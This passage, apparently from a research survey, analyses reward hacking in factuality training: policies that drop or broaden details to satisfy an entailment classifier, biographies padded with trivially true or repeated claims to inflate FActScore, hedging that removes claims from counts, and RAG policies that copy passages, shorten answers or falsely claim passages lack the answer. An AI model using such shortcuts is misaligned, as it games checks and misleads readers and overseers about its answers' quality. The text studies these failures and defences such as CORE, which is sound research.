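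In the largest model the changes were subtler. To find them, the team compared the summaries that the policy wrote for 200 articles at intervals of 4,000 training steps. They picked out 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict flipped from one checkpoint to the next, usually from rejection to acceptance. The policy had dropped a detail, such as a place or a time, in 27 of these cases and replaced something specific with broader wording in 13. It had changed the main claim in 16 and swapped one detail for another in 8. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

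One of the broadened summaries first said that two astronauts had "landed in Florida" and later that they had "returned to Earth". Another first said that Afghan forces had "repelled an advance" by the Taliban on Kunduz and later only that they were "battling" insurgents there, which no longer tells the reader who was winning.

For example, the early summary of a story about a boy's death at a water park reported two arrests "on suspicion of manslaughter", but the later one reported only the arrests. The boy's age also changed, from three to four. If the age was the only mistake, the policy corrected it but also dropped an important, accurate detail. The classifier's verdict doesn't show which change mattered, and the reward doesn't penalize the omission.

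All 60 cases come from the policy with the heavier penalty, which shortened its summaries by an average of only 1.5 words. The policy with the lighter penalty cut four words, so it probably dropped more, but the team did not sort that policy's changes in this way.

### When vagueness is honest

Saying less is often the right choice. The philosopher Paul Grice listed maxims that cooperative speakers follow, including to be as informative as the conversation requires and to say only what they have evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that these can conflict, so a speaker may have to choose between saying too little and saying something without enough evidence. A teaching handout from Sacramento State gives the example of a traveller who asks where C lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France" by someone who doesn't know the town. That answer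 is vague but cooperative. The traveller can reasonably conclude that the speaker knows no more, so the same answer would be misleading, though true, if the speaker had the address.

The same applies to the astronaut summary. If the article doesn't give a landing site, "returned to Earth" is honest caution. If it names a place other than Florida, the broader wording is true, but naming the right place would be a better repair. If it does name Florida, the broader wording is evasive because it withholds a supported fact and suggests that the article didn't give one. The classifier should return a high p in all three cases. A one-sentence summary has to omit most of an article, so an omission is evasive only if the detail matters to the reader, as a suspicion of manslaughter presumably does.

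Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, built a score that separates the two. For each claim in a draft, their system can keep the original, replace it with a coarser version or omit it. A supported specific claim scores 1, a supported coarse one 0.6, an omitted one 0, and any unsupported claim −1. Replacing an unsupported claim with a supported coarse one therefore raises the score by 1.6, while replacing a supported specific claim with a supported coarse one lowers it by 0.4.

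This sets a threshold for being specific. If the coarse version is certain and the specific one has a probability q of being supported, keeping the specific one earns 2q − 1 on average, which beats 0.6 when q is above 80%. The entailment reward has no such threshold, because its NLI term favours the safer claim however small the doubt about the specific one, and only the KL penalty counteracts this. The value of 0.6 is a convention, and someone who needs exact dates would set it lower, but any value below 1 rewards an evasive claim less than a supported specific one.

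Huang and colleagues used this score to edit GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 factual prompts. The share of supported claims rose from 92.3% to 98.7%, and the answers kept 93.8% of their specificity, as measured by the weights. Deleting the doubtful claims did almost as well, with 98.8% supported and 92.5% of the specificity kept. Most of the benefit on these prompts therefore came from identifying the doubtful claims, and rewording them more coarsely instead of deleting them preserved only a little more specificity. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) applies a similar principle to training data by removing only as much low-confidence content as a chosen level of factuality requires.

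### Summaries that the classifier accepted and readers rejected

With the light penalty, the classifier accepted 94.7% of the summaries, but only 56.6% of the human ratings called a summary fully attributable. Part of this gap comes from how the team counted. The 56.6% is a share of individual ratings, and by majority vote 61 of the 100 summaries passed. The raters were also strict, because their instructions told them to answer "no" for any slight deviation. (All three raters agreed on attribution for only 60% of the summaries.)

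Most of the remaining gap is classifier error. Roit and colleagues found that 28 of the 39 summaries that failed the majority vote contained a small addition, typically a name, number, place or job title that the article didn't give. Five contradicted the article and five invented something major. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He was an ambassador, but the addition was unfaithful because the article mentioned him without giving his job.

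The reward classifier had accepted most of these 28 summaries. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied partly on knowledge from its training rather than only on the article. Ramprasad and Wallace found the same weakness in the GPT judge they tested, in 3% of cases where the source contained altered facts. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that newer models may be more prone to it.

Most of the gap between the classifier's verdicts and the human ratings was there before reinforcement learning began, so its size is a poor measure of how far the policy had gamed the classifier. The classifier accepted 63.9% of the supervised model's summaries, while human ratings were positive for 27.3%, a gap of 37 points. With the light penalty, both figures rose by about 30 points and the gap was 38. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, the human figure would have risen much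 less. It did lag somewhat with the heavier penalty, where the gap was 44 points. The supervised model had already learned from XSum to add details, and the reward didn't discourage additions that the classifier couldn't detect.

This limits what further training could achieve. The share of summaries that the classifier rejected fell from 36% to 5%, leaving little for the reward to correct, although readers still faulted 39% of summaries. A better classifier would catch the error about the ambassador but still accept "returned to Earth".

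### Whether larger models resist the shortcut

Roit and colleagues concluded from the smallest model's collapse that higher-capacity models are essential to prevent reward hacking. They suggest this may be because a larger policy is better at satisfying the classifier and the KL penalty together. They also suggest that the frozen supervised model, which is larger too, may give lower probabilities to uninformative summaries, which would make the penalty more effective.

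The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the policy and the frozen model increased in size together. Pairing a small policy with a large frozen model could separate them. The settings may also have been unsuitable for the smallest model, since all three sizes shared them and the main search for good settings used the 11-billion-parameter model. Still, the collapse wasn't inevitable at that size. In the main results, a 220-million-parameter policy averaged 17.7 words per summary, and in the human evaluation a policy of that size scored 38.3% on attribution, nearly level with the largest model's 39.0% at the same α.

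Later work only partly supports the claim about size. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters, 36 times as many as the smallest T5, using each of five methods for improving factuality. With one method, FAITH, the model gave one-word answers to questions that called for long replies. FAITH's fine-tuning examples were short answers, and its reward accepted any reply contained in the correct answer. This training signal explains the one-word answers better than the model's size does.

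A model rewarded for precision alone may also add less relevant facts instead of shortening its answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) warn that such a reward encourages short answers. Yet when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, checking its claims against web searches, the number of supported facts per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0. But a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, and the researchers suspect that some of the facts had become less relevant to the question. The reward formula probably helps explain why the answers didn't shrink. It divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, so a single correct claim earns 0.5 and fifty correct claims earn 0.98.

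Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size more directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers against checklists. At regular intervals, they measured how often three stronger judges unanimously rejected credit that the policy had just begun to earn on checklist items. The rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at all three sizes. When a stronger grader trained the 7-billion-parameter policy, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. In this setting, the rate depended on the quality of the grader rather than the size of the policy. However, the result concerns credit that the grader gave wrongly, whereas a very short summary can earn its entailment score fairly.

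*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied questions about images, found that larger models hacked the reward less, but a 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with the better of two rewards. Pham and colleagues found that a policy with 9 billion parameters, close to the size of Google's largest policy, still drifted toward shorter and emptier answers under a KL penalty.

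## Obvious and repeated claims in biographies

Google's policy raised its entailment score mainly by leaving things out. A writer can also raise the share of claims counted as supported by adding claims that can't fail the check. These are easy to find in a biography, because many sentences are true of anybody.

### How FActScore grades a biography

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems to "Tell me a bio of" each of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. The systems wrote from memory or with web search, and the grader checked the biographies against Wikipedia.

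FActScore is a decompose-then-verify pipeline, like *Ragas*. A language model splits the biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. For each atomic fact, a search component fetches passages from Wikipedia, and another model reads them and labels the fact "true" or "false". The biography's score is its support share, the fraction of its atomic facts labeled "true".

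A system's overall score is its average over the biographies it wrote. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests and scored 58.3%. If each refusal had counted as zero, it would have scored 50.0%.

The score gives every fact the same weight, whether it is a person's main achievement or the fact that they have a name. Because the score doesn't measure recall, Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside it. Their human annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, but the automatic version only labels facts as true or false.

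Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden can score 100% by writing "Biden is a human" ten times. The splitter counts ten facts, and the grader correctly marks each one as supported by Wikipedia. Publishing the number of facts wouldn't reveal the repetition, since ten is a reasonable number for a short biography.

Filler can also hide errors. Suppose a biography has n facts, of which a fraction p are supported, and the writer wants to reach a score of t. The number of safe facts to add is

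$$m = \frac{n\,(t-p)}{1-t}$$

If a biography contains 20 facts and half are wrong, adding 30 obvious or repeated claims that the grader marks as supported raises the score from 50% to 80% (40/50) without correcting any of the ten errors. New, specific facts are more likely to be wrong, particularly late in a text. Min and colleagues found that precision fell towards the end of a biography for all three systems, probably because the best-known facts come first and early errors lead to later ones. Once a model has used the facts it is most likely to get right, it will score higher by repeating itself than by adding new ones.

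### Models tuned to write filler

To find out how far this goes, Jiang and colleagues trained models to write bad biographies. They wrote a few examples of two styles by hand and had Mistral-7B, an open model, produce more of each for people drawn from Wikidata. Then they fine-tuned Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 to write in these styles when given the ordinary biography request.

The uninformative style consists of remarks such as "Adil Rami has certain abilities" and "Song Kang won't live forever". The repetitive style consists of rewordings of one easy fact. One training example gives the nationality of the actress Kalki Koechlin about twenty times. The table gives the scores with and without CORE (the repair explained below) on biographies of people held out for testing.

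| Model and style | FActScore (%) | With CORE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral-7B, uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.35 |

GPT-2 has very little information about most of these people, yet its uninformative biographies outscored Mistral's ordinary ones by 28 points. Its repetitive biographies scored badly. A model can say that somebody exists without any information about them, but Jiang and colleagues suspect that repetition helps only when the model can first get a fact about the person right and then reword it.

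The same thing happened with SAFE, a grader that splits text much as FActScore does but checks the claims against web searches. Mistral's score rose from 61.7% to 84.8% when it wrote in the uninformative style. This style raises scores most where ordinary answers are often wrong. On medical questions, ordinary Mistral already scored 83.4%, and the uninformative style added only 0.2 points.

A second test mixed filler with falsehoods. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, extracted the facts that FActScore had accepted, and had GPT-3.5 falsify each one with a probability of one half. GPT-4o then merged the results into readable text. These damaged biographies scored lower than the originals, as they should, but adding fewer than ten sentences from the tuned models raised their scores above the originals'. With CORE, the damaged biographies never outscored the originals.

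### Filler that nobody asked for

The tuned models imitated filler that people had designed, so they show that filler can inflate the score, but not that a model trained on the score would learn to add filler on its own. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that it would. Their reward for supported claims had made answers longer but less popular with a judge. When they asked their model in an early run who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

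They also tried rewarding detail explicitly, with a bonus that grew with the number of supported claims. This raised precision to 74.5%, about 5 points higher than training on precision alone, and raised supported claims per answer to 38.3. But the judge preferred the new answers even less often, 36.9% of the time. The gains came from general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

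Amatya and colleagues reran this method with about a tenth of the training and counted what they call filler claims, which are supported but don't address the request. The reward rose with the number of filler claims, and 36% of the model's biographies contained some. But this short run doesn't show that training made the model write more filler. Removing claims that a language model judged irrelevant lowered precision on biographies by 4 points for the trained model (from 34.2% to 30.1%) and by 7 for the untrained one. On general factual requests, it lowered precision by 15 points for the trained model and 13 for the untrained one. These drops are upper limits, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals they checked.

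Graders can also create filler themselves when they split a sentence into claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, looked at how SAFE splits a sentence calling Longwood House one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. It produces four claims: that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world. If the praise is unfounded, the first two claims still earn the sentence half marks. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number" from another text.

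Splitting claims more finely doesn't solve this, because there is no natural place to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, observe that a claim about California's ban on plastic bags can be split until it yields "California exists".

### Choosing which claims to count

CORE runs after the text is split into claims and before the claims are checked. It selects a subset of the claims and passes only that subset to the checker. The score is the fraction of the selected claims that are supported.

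Each claim first gets a weight for how surprising it is. Jiang and colleagues wrote a list H of nine claims that are true of more or less anyone with a biography, including "is a person", "breathes", "is famous" and "has some abilities". The weight of a claim c is its surprisal given that list:

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

A claim that follows from the list has a probability near 1 and a weight near zero, and unlikely claims have large weights. The probabilities come from a language model fine-tuned to estimate how probable one sentence makes another. In practice, CORE compares c with each item on the list separately and keeps the smallest surprisal. It then subtracts a small constant from every weight, which makes the weights of the least informative claims negative.

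Selection is an optimization problem. Let x_i be 1 if CORE keeps claim i and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ whenever one of } i, j \text{ entails the other}$$

The constraint prevents CORE from keeping two claims if verifying one would automatically verify the other. This rules out paraphrases, which entail each other, and also weaker versions of a claim that is already in the set. (Another constraint requires a minimum share of the kept claims to follow from the text they came from, because splitters sometimes invent claims.)

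Take an invented biography of a chemist named Lindqvist, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Claim | P given the list | Surprisal | In Wikipedia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Lindqvist is a person. | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes |
| B. Lindqvist is a chemist. | 0.02 | 3.9 | Yes |
| C. Lindqvist works as a chemist. | 0.02 | 3.9 | Yes |
| D. Lindqvist is a Swedish chemist. | 0.001 | 6.9 | Yes |
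| E. Lindqvist won a Nobel Prize in 1987. | 0.0005 | 7.6 | No |

FActScore gives this text 4/5, or 80%. Claims B and C entail each other, D entails both, and B, C, D and E all entail A. CORE can therefore keep at most one of A, B, C and D, and it keeps D, which has the largest weight. It also keeps E, which neither entails D nor follows from it, for a total weight of 14.5. The checker accepts D and rejects E, so the score falls to 50%.

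The weights also affect claims that aren't obvious. If every claim had the same weight, CORE could keep B instead of the more specific D, because both would add the same amount to the total. It would then miss any error in D. In Jiang and colleagues' example of the astronaut Michael Collins, CORE with equal weights might keep "was a pilot" instead of the claim that he was the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969.

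### What CORE still lets through

In the biography test, all four kinds of filler scored below Mistral's ordinary text when CORE was used, and the ordinary text lost only 4.4 points. CORE lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary text more on the medical questions, from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues had no human-made reference scores to compare this with, so the drop could reflect padding in the original answers or good claims that CORE discarded.

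They acknowledge that CORE can't stop every way of inflating a score and that it depends on its entailment models. Swapping one entailment model for another hardly changed the scores of ordinary biographies (the correlations were at least 0.98), but a model under training would look for exactly the sentences that an entailment model misjudges. The list of obvious claims also has to suit the subject, and the nine claims about people would be little help with text about rivers. (The vacuity test that Pham and colleagues use needs no such list, because the question takes its place.)

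CORE also does not fix two older problems. A biography with a single surprising, true claim still scores 100%. And the weights affect which claims are checked, but not how much each one counts toward the score. "Lindqvist won a prize in the 1980s" is surprising enough to be selected, and if the text never names the prize, this vague claim counts as much as the specific one would have.

Surprising claims also aren't always important. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compares two flawed answers to a question about how many planets there are. One wrongly says nine, and the other gives the right number but mixes up the order of Earth and Venus. Both get equally high scores when every claim counts the same. The paper proposes weighting claims by their importance to the question, which a list of generic facts about the subject can't measure.

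### Hedged claims

Unlike vague filler, which is true of anyone, a hedged claim is specific but made with less commitment, as in "Lindqvist may have studied in Uppsala". The effect of hedging on the score depends heavily on how the grader splits the text.

Suppose a biography contains eight supported claims and two guesses that aren't in Wikipedia. If the guesses are stated as fact, the biography scores 8/10. If the writer adds "may" to them, the score depends on how they are split and checked. The splitter could drop the "may", which leaves the score at 8/10 and treats an honest guess as a false assertion. It could keep the word, and the checker would then have to decide whether an article with no mention of Uppsala supports "may have studied in Uppsala". Strictly it doesn't, but a lenient checker might accept the claim because nothing in the article rules it out. Or the splitter could leave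 out the guesses altogether, which makes the score 8/8.

VeriScore, the grader that Song and colleagues built, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. One of its prompts tells the splitter to skip opinions, advice and hypotheticals. An example sentence in the prompt quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett and then says that NBA history "might have been different" had he played elsewhere. The splitter should extract only the quotation. Song and colleagues reasonably argue that counting hypotheticals as failed facts would be unfair to the writer. But when a hedge removes an unsupported claim from the count, the score rises just as if the writer had deleted the claim, even though the reader still sees it.

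VeriScore's final score doesn't prevent this. It is the harmonic mean of precision and estimated recall, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. Hedging the two guesses raises precision without changing the number of supported claims. With K = 10, the final score rises from 0.80 to 0.89.

Claimify, the splitter that Metropolitansky and Larson built, also discards any sentence whose meaning it can't determine from the context, even if part of the sentence is clear and checkable. This avoids attributing claims to the writer that they may not have intended, but any errors in the discarded sentences aren't counted.

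How replies without claims are counted can affect a precision score more than anything the model learned. When Amatya and colleagues tested FAITH, the method that had led to one-word answers, most of the replies it produced to general factual requests contained no claims. Precision was 10.1% when those replies were scored as zero and 78.1% when they were left out.

Words such as "some" and "a" work differently, because the claim usually stays in the count. "Has some abilities" passes easily against a Wikipedia article. But vagueness can also lose points under VeriScore, which counts undecided claims as unsupported. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted about 3%, and left the rest undecided. One undecided claim said that a systematic review about nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019, and the annotators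 couldn't tell which review it meant.

The score for an either-or statement also depends on how the splitter divides it. If Wikipedia lists Lund as Lindqvist's birthplace, it supports "born in Uppsala or Lund". But a splitter that turns this into "born in Uppsala" and "born in Lund" gives it one out of two. Some of the repetitive text that Jiang and colleagues designed lists alternatives when the model lacks the answer, such as saying that a coin "lands head and tail". Counting the two outcomes separately gives this 50% however the coin lands. CORE's weights favour a combined claim over its parts when it is less probable than the product of their probabilities. The combined claim here is false, so the score is 0. This penalises a writer who asserts both alternatives, but a true "or" statement can still get full credit.

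Few studies have measured how much hedging or vagueness changes a claim-based score. The closest result from 2025 is in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, three of the researchers who made CORE. Their method samples many answers to a question, groups them, and writes a claim loose enough to cover as many groups as a chosen level of reliability requires. If a model usually dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2019 or 2016, the method first widens the claim to include 2019, the year closest to 2020. A 7-billion-parameter model using this method was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions, but the researchers deliberately used a grading prompt that doesn't penalize generality. The result shows how much a model can gain from vagueness when the grader accepts it, but not how often ordinary graders accept it.

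Hedging may also lower an answer's score. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested language models as judges of answers with and without phrases expressing confidence or doubt. All the judges, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to answers with such phrases, and phrases expressing doubt lowered scores more. These judges graded answers directly instead of splitting them into claims, so the finding may not apply to FActScore or VeriScore.

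The main gap is that claim-based graders rarely record hedges. *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark for uncertainty in long answers, notes that the studies of long-form factuality it reviews don't examine whether answers express uncertainty, or whether they do so accurately. *LoGU* (2024) measures this with one score for the accuracy of what a model asserts and another for its expressions of doubt. A doubt counts as justified if the model gets the same fact wrong when asked about it directly. A model that put "may" in front of facts it gets right when asked would lose points on the second score.

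## Retrieval-augmented answers trained on the share of supported sentences

Obvious claims raise a biography's score because they almost never fail the check. When the grader has the retrieved passages, a model can always copy a sentence from them, and that sentence is almost as likely to pass. Pham and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, using the share of supported sentences as the reward. The reward rose in every run, mostly because the models copied more, wrote less or put less information in each sentence.

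The training set had 3,689 questions. Most came from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, with five passages for each question. The checker was a 7-billion-parameter version of *MiniCheck* with the usual threshold of 0.5. The model was instructed to write a complete answer in its own words, to use only the passages, and to say so if they didn't contain the answer. The reward did not measure whether the model used its own words.

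### What counts as copied

To measure copying, a program marks every run of five consecutive words in the answer that also appears in the passages. The copy share is the fraction of words marked. A sentence with a copy share of at least 50% is copied, and any other sentence is authored. A sentence is vacuous if the question alone would support it. An authored sentence is grounded if the passages support it and it isn't vacuous.

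In the bridge example, the test counts "Repairs will cost £4 million" as copied. It counts "Repair work will cost £4 million" as authored, because its longest match with the notice is only four words. It counts "Inspectors found cracks in two of the piers" as copied, because its longest match is six of its eight words, a copy share of 75%. The bridge table, however, presented that sentence as part of an answer in the model's own words.

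This rough test misses light paraphrase, but the checker's bias toward sentences that resemble the passages doesn't depend on the five-word limit. Pham and colleagues sorted authored, non-vacuous sentences from two models into three equal groups by their similarity to the closest sentence in the passages. The checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar group and 91.4% of the most similar.

### Why copying pays

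Before any training, Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On ASQA, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B, the largest of the four, wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. Across all four models and four datasets, the checker rejected sentences the models wrote themselves between 1.8 and 8.1 times as often as copied ones. The difference was largest on ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

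Human labels show the same pattern, so it isn't just a result of checkers' tendency to favour overlapping words. RAGTruth, the other source of training questions, also contains model-written answers in which people have marked the unsupported words. Among 131,087 sentences, 12.2% of the authored ones contained an error, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. The error rate was 13.7% in the tenth of sentences that copied least and 0.6% in the tenth that copied most. Part of this gap probably arises because a model can copy an answer only if a passage states it. When the passages don't contain the answer or need combining, the model has to write its own sentence, and mistakes are also likely.

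The effect on the reward follows from simple algebra. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which a fraction ρ are copied. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker supports, and s_a the share of the authored ones. The answer then has nρs_c supported copied sentences and n(1 − ρ)s_a supported authored ones. Dividing the total by n gives

$$R = \rho\, s_c + (1-\rho)\, s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

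When copied sentences pass more often than sentences the model writes itself, the reward rises linearly with the share of copied sentences. Suppose the graderNmarks 80% of the model's own sentences and 95% of copied ones as supported. If the model copies 40% of its sentences, the reward is 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86. If it copies 90%, the reward is 0.935, even though its own sentences are no more reliable than before.

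To gain as much by writing better, a model that copies 40% of its sentences would have to raise the support rate of its own sentences, s_a, from 0.80 to 0.925, which means eliminating more than 60% of the unsupported ones. Copying also reduces the reward for improving those sentences. Each point added to s_a raises the reward by 1 − ρ points, where ρ is the share of sentences copied, so it is worth 0.6 points at 40% copying and only 0.1 at 90%.

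Even without training, the copy share rose for every model on every dataset when Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of the eight sampled answers.

### How GRPO assigns credit

The main training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm introduced by the AI company DeepSeek. It compares a group of answers to the same question, here eight, and gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly the update favours or discourages it:

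$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

R_i is the reward of answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. The update makes all of those tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose answers barely differ. If seven answers score 100% and the eighth scores 90%, the eighth gets an advantage of about −2.6, the same as if it had scored zero. The small difference in support between copied and authored sentences can therefore produce large updates.

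Because the whole answer shares one advantage, GRPO can also reward and punish the wrong sentences. Here are two invented answers to the bridge question:

| Answer | Text | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cracks in the piers forced the closure. The crossing should open again in October. Repairs will cost £4 million. | 3/3 | +1 |
| B | Damaged piers are the reason for the closure. October is the planned reopening date. The other seven piers are sound. | 2/3 | −1 |

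The update makes the copied sentence about cost more probable, even though the question wasn't about cost. It also makes B's first two sentences less probable, although both are accurate and answer the question. If B had left out its last sentence, both answers would have scored 100% and the update wouldn't have changed the probability of either.

Pham and colleagues used the sampled answers to count how often GRPO would push each kind of sentence up rather than down. GRPO would leave about a third of all sentences where they are, because their answer's reward equals the group's mean. Of the rest, it would push up 75.5% of grounded sentences, 72.0% of copied ones, 58.8% of vacuous ones and 20.7% of unsupported authored ones. So GRPO discourages unsupported sentences but barely distinguishes copied sentences from grounded ones.

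The first two figures make writing new sentences look a little safer than it is, because there is no guarantee that a sentence the model writes itself will be grounded. Across all authored sentences, GRPO pushes up about 61% of those it moves, compared with 72% for copied sentences.

### What the models learned

The table gives the results on ASQA's 948 test questions. Exact match is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the model's text. All columns except words are percentages.

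| Model and training | Reward | Exact match | Words | Copy share | Refusals | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
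| DPO, copy-matched pairs | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 87.3 | 35.2 | 24.0 | 45.5 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| GRPO | 99.8 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 58.9 |

Under plain GRPO, with no penalty, Qwen's answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and its copy share nearly doubled. By the end, 81% of its answers contained no authored sentence. The answers shortened first, within the first quarter of training, and the copy share passed 70% by the halfway point.

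Copying alone can't explain a reward of 98.9%. The checker accepted 95.8% of the sentences that the untrained model copied, so answers made entirely of such sentences would earn about 95.8% on average. The policy must also have learned either to choose the sentences the checker was most likely to accept or to stop before reaching one it might reject.

The trained model's short answers kept about 61% of the exact matches in 19% of the words, so some of what disappeared was probably padding. But losing the other 39% is still a large loss, because exact match counts facts that the questions ask for.

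The same reward and algorithm led Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, to nearly stop copying. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Such sentences earned an almost perfect reward, but exact match was 0.5%. A second checker, not used in training, correctly accepted 99.8% of the sentences the model wrote itself.

Copying is therefore only one of the easy ways to raise this reward. Pham and colleagues don't explain why the two models went in different directions, and they trained each of these policies only once, so another run might have ended differently.

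### What the KL penalty changed

Adding a KL penalty kept Qwen's copy share on ASQA at its original level, but the answers became shorter, the vacuous share rose and refusals more than doubled. The penalty didn't stop the Llama models from copying. Llama-3.2-3B's average copy share across five test datasets rose from 40% to 49%.

The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form as the one for the entailment reward on news summaries:

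$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Consider two answers of four sentences each, one fully supported and one with a single unsupported sentence. Their rewards differ by 0.25. At β = 0.04, the value used here, the formula multiplies the odds in favour of the fully supported answer by e^6.25, or about 500. If β were ten times larger, the factor would be only 1.9. (GRPO's division by σ weakens the penalty further, because it magnifies the reward but not the KL term.)

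Pham and colleagues conclude from the formula that no value of β removes the shortcuts, since a stronger penalty shrinks the improvement and the shortcut together. The formula does show that changing β leaves the direction of the pressure the same. But they trained with only one value of β above zero, so it is unclear how much real improvement a different penalty could have kept for the same amount of damage.

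The increase in refusals is also less clearly a fault than the other changes. It was largest on ELI5, where Qwen's refusals rose from 4% to 46%. But according to Gemma-4-31B, a language model used as a judge, the passages contained the answer to only about a quarter of the ELI5 questions. The model was supposed to say when the answer was missing, so by this standard it refused far too rarely before training. Across all four models, 79% of the refusals by policies with the KL penalty were on questions the passages didn't answer.

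The others were plain failures. When asked about the tax rate for lottery winnings in California, the smaller Qwen model replied that the passages did not contain the answer, even though one of them stated that California doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery.

Overall, the answers got slightly worse. Gemma and a second judge model compared whole answers from the KL policies with the untrained models' answers. Counting each tie as half a win, the KL policies won 43.6% and 43.4% of the time.

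### What the copy penalty changed

A more direct defence is to penalize copying by training the policy on R − λc, where c is the answer's copy share. Pham and colleagues set λ to the gap s_c − s_a in the model's own samples, 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B, so that a copied sentence would on average receive no more reward than an authored one.

Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model refused 64.5% of the ASQA questions and 95% of the ELI5 questions. The Llama models mainly shortened their answers, to between 56% and 89% of their original length.

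Refusals make up almost two thirds of Qwen's answers on ASQA, yet the average reward is 92.0%, so the checker must have accepted most of the refusals as supported. A typical refusal was "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question." The checker also accepted this sentence when given the question in place of the passages, which makes some sense because the question doesn't contain its own answer. Most of the vacuous sentences in this row are probably refusals.

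Many of these refusals falsely claimed that the passages didn't contain the answer. Across the four models, Gemma rated the passages as fully or partly answering 47.2% of the questions that the copy-penalty policies refused. The policies therefore also benefited from the checker's failure to reject false claims, whereas Llama's sentences about films and songs were true. A checker that recognized false refusals would remove part of the incentive to refuse, though the policies could still give short or empty answers.

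### What preference training changed

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable and the other less so. Pham and colleagues sampled the pairs from the untrained model and always preferred the answer with the higher share of supported sentences. Copying rose from 38.8% to 53.4%.

They then tried to control for copying by using only pairs whose copy shares differed by at most two points and whose lengths differed by at most one sentence. The copy share still rose, to 44.9%. They argue that preferring better-supported answers draws the model toward the passages even when neither answer in a pair copies more. This fits the finding that the checker favours close paraphrases, since a model that learns to stay close to the source will sometimes repeat it word for word.

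The copy-matched version did the least damage of the methods in the table. It lowered exact match by 1.7 points and left refusals and the vacuous share unchanged. It also raised the reward the least, by 3.3 points.

### What copying costs a reader

Copied answers had already been a problem in commercial products. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, four early systems that answered questions with citations to web pages. The study collected responses to 1,450 queries in February and March 2023 and had 34 annotators rate them. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

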